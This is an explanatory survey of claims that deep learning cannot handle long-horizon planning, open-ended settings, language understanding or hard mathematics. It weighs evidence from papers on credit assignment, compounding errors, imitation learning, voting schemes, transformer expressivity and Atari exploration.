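# Claims that deep learning cannot plan far ahead, leave toy worlds, understand language or do hard mathematics, and the evidence on each

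## The four claims and who made them

In deep learning, engineers train a neural network of many layers on data or reward instead of writing out the rules a computer system should follow. It became the leading technique in artificial intelligence after 2012, when it set new records at recognising objects in photographs. From about 2017, critics and some practitioners argued that it could not plan far ahead, work outside games and other toy worlds, understand language or reason in an open-ended way, or do difficult mathematics. They meant different things by "cannot", so a result that refutes one version of a claim may not refute another.

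### Networks, rewards and text

A neural network is a set of simple units in layers, with adjustable connections between them. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018), a cognitive scientist at New York University and longtime critic of deep learning, explains how a network learns to recognize handwritten digits. The input units receive an image's pixels, the output units stand for the possible digits, and layers of hidden units lie between. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error, a procedure called gradient descent. After enough examples, the network has learned to map images to digits. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and its makers trained it on roughly a million images from about a thousand categories.

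Reinforcement learning uses no labels. The system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts to collect more reward. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, used this method to train networks that turn the pixels of Atari video games into joystick positions. Each game is a toy world, meaning a simulated setting with fixed rules, easy restarts and a clear score.

Each decision is a step, and the planning horizon is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and its intended result. Long horizons make credit assignment hard, because any of thousands of earlier actions might have caused a reward. Training setups also discount future rewards, so a reward *r* that is *k* steps ahead counts as γ^*k* × *r*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The weight falls to one half after ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps, which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for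 γ = 0.999. Rewards far beyond that span, called the discount horizon, barely affect what the system learns. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one proposed remedy, the system learns sub-goals or sub-skills and plans over those, so a task of several thousand steps becomes a few dozen choices.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) continue whatever passage the user supplies. GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2. Researchers call this approach scaling, which means adding computation, data and parameters while changing the method very little.

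### What "cannot" might mean

Someone who writes that deep learning cannot do a task may mean that, in principle, no neural network could do it, whatever its size and training. They may instead mean that the methods of the day would not succeed at practical scale, with any amount of data and computation that people could afford. Or the claim may cover only systems so far, meaning those that existed when it was written.

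Different kinds of claim need different evidence. One successful network of any design refutes the claim that deep learning cannot do something in principle. Refuting a claim about practical scale requires the same methods to succeed on a larger budget, without researchers having to invent something first. A claim about the systems built so far is true or false on the day it is published, and later progress doesn't change that.

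Deciding what counts as "the same methods" is harder than it looks. Suppose engineers take a language model, train it by reinforcement on long written solutions and connect it to a search program. The result still depends on a neural network and gradient descent, so it refutes a claim in principle. It is debatable whether this is also the 2018 method with a larger budget, and whether several of the claims below are true depends on the answer.

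### Long horizons

François Chollet, a Google researcher who wrote the deep learning library Keras, made the broadest claim about planning. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras Blog, he said that deep learning models could not do programming, scientific reasoning or long-term planning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". TOPBOTS reported that, at the AI By The Bay conference, he called current algorithms "terrible at planning".

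Chollet reasoned that because gradient descent requires every layer to transform its input smoothly, a whole network is a long chain of smooth transformations from one space to another. Training can find the right chain only where examples cover the input space densely. He argued that most computer programs cannot be expressed as a smooth mapping that a network of practical size could represent and learn. Networks struggle to plan because planning involves situations that the training examples don't cover. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, with labels or rewards, whereas people can work out the physics and need only one launch or a few. He thought more layers and more data would relieve the problem only superficially.

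Chollet said that most programs cannot be expressed as a smooth mapping, which sounds like a limit in principle, but he also referred to "practically-sized" networks and "current" techniques, which suggest a limit of practical scale. He did offer a concrete test, saying that even with millions of product descriptions and the source code engineers wrote for each, nobody could train a model to read a description and generate the codebase.

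People building such systems made a narrower version of the claim. In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that had begun to beat amateurs at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that long horizons would need fundamentally new advances, such as hierarchical methods. This claim is about practical scale, and it specifies what was thought to be missing. An existing algorithm that planned over long horizons with more computation and no hierarchy would refute it, and OpenAI said its own system had done so.

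OpenAI described the belief and declared it wrong in the same post. A company with a surprising result has some reason to describe the earlier consensus as firm, and OpenAI cited no survey of the field. Chollet's post from the year before is independent evidence that at least one prominent researcher held a similar view. In January 2018, Marcus also expected networks to struggle with planning that required complex hierarchical structure, though he wrote only a few lines about it.

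### Toy worlds

In August 2019 Marcus published an essay in *Wired* about DeepMind's finances. According to *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he cited losses of $572 million in one year and more than $1 billion over three. He took the lack of a payoff as a sign that deep reinforcement learning, DeepMind's main line of research, was a dead end. He argued that it had not brought general intelligence or practical goals such as self-driving cars any closer, and that it was drawing money away from approaches based on cognitive science.

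Six months later, Marcus (2020) made the point more carefully in *The Next Decade in AI*, writing that systems that do one thing well had proved "powerful in the context of games" but had "not yet proven adequate" in the open-ended real world. He contrasted Go with the Apollo 13 mission, where engineers had to improvise a repair to a damaged spacecraft's air filter while the crew ran short of air. Nobody can practise such a problem a million times. He had also argued in 2018 that success inside a game could be less robust than it looked. One of DeepMind's Atari systems failed at the brick-breaking game Breakout after testers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

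The words "not yet" limit this claim to systems so far, and people disputed it as soon as it appeared. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already listed production uses, including Facebook's use of the method to send notifications and to load videos in advance. Marcus's critics pointed to the cooling of Google's data centres. But a notification system can easily run an enormous number of trials and gets a quick, countable response to each, and these conditions are much of what makes a game easy to learn. Such examples show that the method was in use outside the laboratory, but they do little to answer the objection about open-ended settings.

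Practitioners described the same gap without the pessimism. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote that reinforcement learning had proven its worth in artificial domains but was only beginning to succeed in real ones. They blamed assumptions that rarely hold in practice, listed these as separate engineering challenges, and expected a method that met all of them to be ready for many real problems.

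### Language and open-ended reasoning

Marcus gave language a central place in his 2018 paper. He listed ten limitations of deep learning:

1. It needs very large amounts of data, while a person can learn an invented word from a single definition.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly, as with the altered Breakout screens.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as one clause inside another.
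4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the reader must conclude something that the text leaves unsaid.
5. It is opaque: developers cannot tell what its millions of parameters stand for.
6. It does not combine easily with prior knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
7. It has no built-in way to tell causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world, like the game of Go and unlike politics or economics.
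9. It is right much of the time in a given domain, yet easy to fool.
10. Engineers find it hard to build on, because good behaviour in one set of circumstances guarantees nothing in another.

Marcus traced many of these to one fault, which he had studied in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, with numbers written in binary, and showed them only even numbers. The networks learned the examples and handled some even numbers they had not seen. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, they answered 14, or 1110. The last digit had been zero in every training example, so the last output unit had learned to give zero instead of copying its input. A person sees that one rule applies to all four digits. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between known examples and fail outside the space those examples cover. Readers keep meeting sentences outside that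 space, because the number of possible sentences has no limit and small changes can alter the meaning. For example, "John promised Mary to leave" does not mean the same as "John promised to leave Mary". He cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

The paper is more hedged than its reputation as a prophecy of failure suggests. Nine of its ten headings contain "thus far". Marcus wrote that nothing was wrong with the underlying mathematics and that, with infinite data and computation, there might be little need for any other technique. He granted that networks could in principle represent any finite deterministic mapping, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's view that they are very limited in what they can represent. Marcus's claim is about practical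 scale, or what networks can learn from the data people actually have. He proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation, which means explicit operations on variables, as in algebra and ordinary software.

His position hardened over time. In 2020 he wrote that systems without structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", which had placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's at "my mom's house". This claim would not apply to a network that formed such models by itself from text. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), he criticized scaling directly. GPT-3 had continued a story about a glass of cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it by having the drinker die. He argued that larger models were better at predicting the next word, but that this was a poor measure of comprehension. He added that the "scaling laws" researchers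 had found were only observed trends, which might stop. He would be proved wrong if a larger network of the same kind, without symbolic machinery, drew everyday inferences as reliably as a person does.

Others did claim that deep learning cannot, even in principle, understand language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns in two people's messages. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) summarises their argument that the octopus might pass for a human correspondent for a while, but that sufficiently complicated queries would expose it, because it has met only the form of the messages and has no access to what they are about. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) contrasts this position, and the related description of language models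 as "stochastic parrots", with the view that the gap in understanding is mostly one of scale. Nadin (2017), in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest*, went further and held that digital computation of any kind is "closed to meaning".

Test scores can refute the prediction about complicated queries, but not the view that a system without contact with the world lacks meaning however well it answers. Researchers who dispute that view examine the models' internals instead. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the numerical codes language models learn for words map onto the codes vision models learn from images, closely enough to pick out visual concepts from text alone. If so, text contains more of the world's structure than the octopus story allows. A defender of the story can still answer that capturing the world's structure is not the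 same as referring to things in it.

### Difficult mathematics

The claim about mathematics came from researchers who were otherwise impressed by scaling. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions and tested Transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, on them. No model got more than 6.9% right. They estimated that if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They called that impractical and concluded that strong results would probably need new algorithms.

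Their GPT-2 results are enough to reproduce the estimate. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as model size grew from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives 10^35 parameters. The figure is very sensitive to the slope. Twice the gain per tenfold increase would lower it to about 10^22, and the slope comes from models that solved less than 7% of the problems.

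Of the four claims, this is the most explicit about practical scale, and it states its condition: "if scaling trends continue". It would be refuted if larger Transformers scored highly without new algorithms. High scores that depended on new algorithms would support it, even though they would also show that deep learning can do the mathematics.

The table sets the claims side by side.

| Claim | Who and when | Sense of "cannot" | What would refute it |
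|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning and programming | Chollet, Keras Blog, May 2017 | Between in principle and practical scale | A model that learns from examples to turn a product description into a codebase |
| Long horizons | OpenAI, June 2018, as a belief it had abandoned | Practical scale | An existing algorithm that plans far ahead with more computation and no hierarchy |
| Toy worlds | Marcus in *Wired*, August 2019; Marcus, February 2020 | So far | A system already at work, at that date, in an open-ended setting |
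| Language and open-ended reasoning | Marcus, January 2018; Nautilus, March 2022 | Practical scale | A larger network, without symbolic machinery, that draws everyday inferences as reliably as people |
| Meaning from text alone | Bender and Koller, 2020 | In principle | Good answers to complicated queries, for the prediction; no test score, for the view about meaning |
| Difficult mathematics | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Practical scale | High scores from larger models without new algorithms |

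### The order of events

The dates do not fit the account some advocates of scaling have since given, in which critics gave up games, then the real world, then language, and fell back on mathematics. Chollet denied in a single 2017 post that deep learning could plan, program or have any human-like understanding. Marcus published his objections about language five months before OpenAI's announcement about Dota, and he traced them to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had raised similar doubts about an earlier generation of neural networks in 1988. He was still citing games in 2022. His *Nautilus* essay emphasizes a competition at the end of 2021 in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for every play, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

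The critics did not share a single position. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that scaling was "automatically solving most other text-based tasks", a year before Marcus denied that it was producing comprehension. OpenAI gave up the claim about long horizons but, in the same announcement, treated usefulness outside games as still to be demonstrated. Chollet thought deep learning alone could not reason, but at the time he was using it to guide a search program towards mathematical proofs. None of Marcus's ten limitations concerns mathematics.

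AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), by Robert Long and Asya Bergal, gives some idea of what sceptics thought important at the time. Long and Bergal collected published arguments from well-known critics and from colleagues' recommendations. Their list of capacities that current methods might never supply includes causal models, compositionality (the ability to combine known parts into new meanings, for which they cite Fodor and Pylyshyn), symbolic rules, hierarchical structure, transfer between tasks and common sense. Of the four claims, only the one about language appears in recognisable form, as the list doesn't mention planning, games or mathematics. Long and Bergal were looking for obstacles to human-level AI in general, so they may have passed over complaints about particular tasks. They also deliberately excluded arguments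 that a machine could perform like a person and still lack some inner quality.

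## Theoretical arguments that there must be a limit

Some critics have tried to derive a limit from the mathematics of learning. For reinforcement learning, they argue that a late reward gives little information about which action led to it, and that a system trying actions at random may never reach a reward. For language models, they argue that small errors accumulate over a long output, and that a network of fixed depth can do only so much computation before it answers. The mathematics is sound in each case, but its implications for a working system depend on assumptions that engineers can often change.

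### Credit assignment

In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, a neural network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the system picks actions at random according to those probabilities. After a complete attempt, called an episode, the algorithm adds up the reward. It then makes every action in the episode slightly more likely if the total was above average, or slightly less likely if it was below. If only three of an episode's 1,000 actions decided the outcome, the algorithm still adjusts the other 997 in the same way. Those adjustments cancel out over many episodes, but they add noise to the update from each one.

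*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) works out how fast the noise grows with the length of an episode. Let *R* be the total reward from an episode of *T* steps. The algorithm estimates how to change the network by multiplying *R* by a sum of *T* terms, one per action. Each term is the change that would make that action more likely. If no single action is strongly correlated with *R*, which the paper assumes is true of any hard problem, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of *R* times the variance of the sum. The *T* terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows nearly in proportion to *T*.

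Averaging over *N* episodes divides the variance by *N*. If the variance of *R* stays the same, making episodes ten times as long therefore requires ten times as many of them, and about a hundred times as many steps in total. A laboratory with a hundred times the computation could run that many steps. Long horizons therefore need much more computation, but the argument doesn't establish a length at which learning has to stop.

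Engineers can also reduce this difficulty. Discounting reduces the effective number of steps. A value function, a learned prediction of the future reward from each situation, has a similar effect because it lets the algorithm judge an action soon after the system takes it. Salimans and colleagues warn that both methods can bias the estimate. Discounting does so when actions have long-lasting effects, the case that matters for planning.

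Their own method, evolution strategies, avoids the problem by making random changes to the network's parameters, playing a whole episode with each altered network, and moving the parameters towards the versions that scored well. The randomness enters once per episode, so this source of variance doesn't depend on the episode length *T*. With 1,440 parallel workers, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. With about the same computation as an established policy-gradient method, it did better on 23 Atari games and worse on 28. Since a method free of this noise did no better overall, the noise was probably only one of several difficulties in those games.

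### Exploration

The variance argument depends on the system sometimes earning a reward. If the system must instead make 20 choices between two options and is rewarded only when all 20 are right, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^20, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average before it has anything to learn from. With 40 choices it needs about 1.1 trillion. Doubling the number of choices squares the number of attempts, and no plausible growth in computing can keep up for long. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, became the standard example.

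This limit is much harsher than the one from credit assignment, but it applies only if the system chooses blindly and gets no partial credit. With one reward after the tenth choice, the system needs about 1,024 attempts to get the first ten choices right and another 1,024 to get the last ten right. If a wrong choice ends the attempt and the system can see where it went wrong, it needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure reveals the correct option for one choice.

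Prior knowledge helps even without extra rewards. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that people often prefer imitation learning to reinforcement learning because it removes the need to explore. A language model trained on human text starts from imitation in much the same way. If the imitation makes each of the 20 choices correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting all of them right is 12%, and the system gets its first reward after about eight attempts instead of a million. Reinforcement learning can take over from there. However, the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of choices, and at 90% per choice, a chain of 200 would take about 1.4 billion attempts.

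In *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, an essay on why language models fall short, Lunt accepts that knowledge shrinks a search but uses this to argue against the models. He writes that there are at least 10^120 possible games of chess, but only around 10^40 without obvious blunders. People found the patterns that rule out the rest over centuries of play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero found its own patterns for Go by playing millions of games against itself. Lunt argues that language models take their patterns from human writing and are basically incapable of discovering new ones, because discovery happens during a training process like AlphaGo Zero's and not when a finished network runs. He grants that a model could in theory learn chess from scratch by writing out games and noting what it learned, but says this would take an absurd amount of time and money. His claim is therefore about practical scale,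 and it rests on his estimate of the time and money needed and his own experience with the models, not on the arithmetic of exponential search alone.

### Compounding error

The best-known argument against language models uses the same multiplication of probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at New York University and Meta, has argued since 2023 that this design is doomed. In the slides for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. He adds that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

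If every step in a chain must succeed, and the chance of success at each step is *p*, then the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. The length that a system completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. The same formula gives the half-life of a discounted reward.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
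| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw the opposite conclusion from this constant-failure formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks like a tiny gain on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of task that a system can finish. Raising it to 99.75% doubles that length again. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to flatten while the length of achievable tasks grows exponentially, as in the trend that the evaluation group METR reports for software tasks. Even if LeCun's formula were right, it would set a limit only for a fixed *e*, so establishing a lasting limit would also require showing that *e* cannot keep falling.

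There is also good reason to doubt the formula, because it depends on several assumptions. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes another version of the slide, which includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that the error probability must be the same at every position and that the model must never recover from a mistake.

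The result changes if a system can recover from its errors. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which a system that is off track has some chance at each step of getting back on. Suppose a system leaves the track with probability 1% per step and, once off, returns with probability 10%. In the long run it is on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, and this share doesn't fall as it takes more steps. The model fits tasks where only the final state counts, such as writing a program that must pass its tests in the end, but not tasks where every step must be right the first time. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test against data and reports no measurements.

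A defender of LeCun could reply that *e* should count only errors that later output cannot repair, which makes recovery impossible by definition. But *e* would then no longer be the rate of visible mistakes, which people can measure, and there would be no obvious reason for it to be the same at every token.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text, the "key" tokens, depend strongly on distant context. They assume that the other tokens have a much lower error rate, which approaches zero as context accumulates. In a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens, a 1% error rate on the key tokens alone gives a 40% chance of a fully correct text, compared with 0.004% if the same rate applies to all tokens. But if the share of key tokens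 stays at 9%, the decay is still exponential, only slower. It can be slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, a hypothesis the paper supports with indirect evidence. The paper describes its framework as a synthesis of other work and has not fitted it to data from a single benchmark.

### The same argument for imitation

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published an older and more rigorous version of the compounding argument, for imitation learning, in 2010. Suppose a system that copies an expert makes mistakes at a rate ε in situations the expert would reach. A mistake can put the system in a situation the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and may go on failing until the end. Over *H* steps it has *H* chances to make such a mistake, and each mistake can lose up to *H* steps of reward, so the total loss can reach about ε*H*².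 With an error rate of 0.1%, the loss can reach 10 steps' worth of reward over 100 steps and the entire reward over 1,000 steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can improve on this quadratic growth, even one that can ask the expert what to do as it goes along. The paper's intuitive explanation for the growth is that the learner cannot get back on track.

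The additional assumptions are mild for neural networks. If one wrong action adds only a fixed amount of loss because the expert could recover from it, a learner that asks for advice in the situations it actually reaches has a total loss that grows only in proportion to *H*. Foster and colleagues prove that plain copying from records can also achieve linear growth, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, some network in the class under study could reproduce the expert exactly, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. The quadratic result applies when a system learns a separate rule for each step. A neural network usually has one set of parameters for all steps, so what it learns at one step helps at the others.

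Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy an expert in a walking simulation and in the Atari game *BeamRider*. With total reward scaled to the same range, performance did not worsen as the horizon grew. In language generation, performance was also largely independent of length, though the pattern was less tidy. The proof for consistent experts does not carry over directly to human writing, because people continue the same sentence in many different ways. For experts whose behaviour varies, they show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether a system can recover from its mistakes.

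### What happens to errors in practice

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) compared the independent-error formula with the accuracy of three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They used about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing a list. The formula fitted poorly. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to some length and then dropped, and for long tasks it fell as a power of the length rather than exponentially. They suggest that small inaccuracies in the network's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier tokens relevant to the next one, add up until they cross a threshold. Their own two-parameter curve matched most of the results, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

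Dependence between errors can also lower a model's accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors on repetitive tasks grew faster than in proportion to length, and that accuracy dropped sharply somewhere between about 10 and 300 items. Those lengths are far below the models' context limits, so running out of context cannot be the cause.

Sinha and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this point, because they removed planning and knowledge from the task. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested fell below 50%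 accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, so the constant-failure formula overestimated how well these models would do. To find out why accuracy declined, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals it contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of errors with another error. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct record, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

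The reasoning models in this test did not have this weakness. Versions of Qwen3 that wrote out their reasoning were still as accurate at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the constant-failure formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. The researchers caution that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks offer many possible actions and more than one workable plan.

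### Voting on every step

Engineers can also correct errors from outside the network. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of completing them all without an error is about 1 in 10^4,577.

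Their system, MAKER, splits the solution into single moves and works in three stages:

1. For each move, it calls a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.
2. It throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, since the researchers found that such replies often came with confused reasoning.
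3. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer on to the next step.

In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the right answer then wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). At *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. At *k* = 4, it goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the chance rises to 99%. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini got more than 99% of single moves right, so the researchers chose *k* = 3, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

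The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step and that errors in repeated attempts are independent. The second assumption nearly failed at a few steps, which had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one step needed 18 rounds. How finely the system divides the work also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn, while MAKER voted after every move. Voting on whole answers is less effective when they are long, because correct answers become rare and incorrect ones tend to differ from one another.

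MAKER is a counterexample to the claim that errors must overwhelm any long process built on a token-by-token model. Whether it counts as LeCun's "major redesign" is debatable, since the network is ordinary and only the software that calls it is new. MAKER is less relevant to planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt and decided in advance what a step was. They describe their result as being about execution, and leave open whether important real problems can be divided into steps this small.

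### Expressivity

LeCun also argues in his slides that language models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output and so have "weak representational power". This resembles Chollet's 2017 claim that chains of smooth transformations cannot express most programs. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a forum post that collects reasons for doubt about larger models, gives an informal version. According to the post, neural networks resemble fixed circuits, while intelligence needs something closer to programs, which can store values in variables and operate on them.

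For transformers, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this intuition into theorems. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. It can process a longer input in parallel, but it gets no more layers for sequential steps. They proved in 2023 that a single pass can compute only what a class of highly parallel, constant-depth circuits can, if the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits cannot solve certain step-by-step problems at every length, such as following five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps and saying where each ends up. Nobody has proved this, so the conclusion that a single pass cannot solve these problems depends on that belief being true.

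The theorem covers a single pass, but a model that writes out a chain of thought makes many. It can write down where the cups are after each swap and read that back before doing the next, so writing more text makes up for its fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of steps it can write grows polynomially with the length of the input. Raju and Netrapalli rely on such results when they assume that an error-free transformer exists for each of their tasks, given unlimited precision and as many intermediate tokens as it needs.

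If transformers may write down their intermediate work, this answers the claim that they cannot do long computations in principle. It leaves the practical claim open, because a proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that gradient descent will find them from the available data. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* illustrates the difference with a lookup table, which could predict text arbitrarily well if it had enough entries, but nobody could build one that large.

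The limit on a single pass is also a poor guide to what models do. Constant-depth circuits like those in the theorem can add up a long list of numbers, because addition can be done largely in parallel. Yet Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 (roughly 670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (roughly a trillion) could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without written reasoning. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100.

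## Matches in games and the claim about long horizons

By 2018, several years of failed experiments supported the belief that long horizons would need new methods. The best-known failures were on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms. To earn the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play many other Atari games from their pixels, but *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that it still scored 0 on this one after 200 million frames.

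DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge reflected the weaknesses of one algorithm as well as the difficulty of the game. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen noted in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) that purely random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN acted on every fourth frame, so 200 million frames gave it 50 million steps, enough for a random player to find about 100 rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues add in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that later systems reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

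### Irpan's catalogue

In February 2018, a robotics researcher at Google published a long list of such failures, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018). Irpan wrote that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he expected to be right at least 70% of the time. One of the best Atari systems of the day needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match people on the median game, though most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. A simulated robot arm, rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face, tipped the block over instead of lifting it. A simulated two-legged runner learned to move forward on its back. When Irpan trained a system ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random starting conditions, three runs failed.

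The essay is good evidence that reinforcement learning was wasteful and unreliable in 2018, but most of these tasks were short, so it is weaker evidence about long horizons. Its list of conditions that make learning easier is more useful here: almost unlimited experience, a simplified version of the problem, a system that can compete against itself, a reward that is clear and hard to game, and a short delay between action and consequence. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised.

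### Later results on Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues gave their system a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They fixed one network's parameters at random values and trained another network to predict its output for each screen. A network predicts badly on inputs unlike its training examples, so a large error indicated a new screen and brought a large bonus. The system averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for an average person and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the game's own rewards also improved performance a good deal.

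The researchers wrote that exploration involving "coordinated decisions over long time horizons" was beyond their method. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The last room lies behind two doors, so to reach it the player has to leave two easier doors shut and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. The system did this only rarely, by accident.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, had more success with Go-Explore, a program they developed at Uber. It repeats four steps:

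1. It picks a promising situation from an archive of those it has already reached.
2. It returns there by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It takes random actions from that point.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.

A network then learns from the best recordings, with random disturbances added so that it cannot just replay them. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points without any information specific to the game. When its makers organised the archive by room, position, level and number of keys, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The first paper on the program, *Go-Explore* (2019), reports that the best earlier methods of rewarding novelty had averaged around 11,500.

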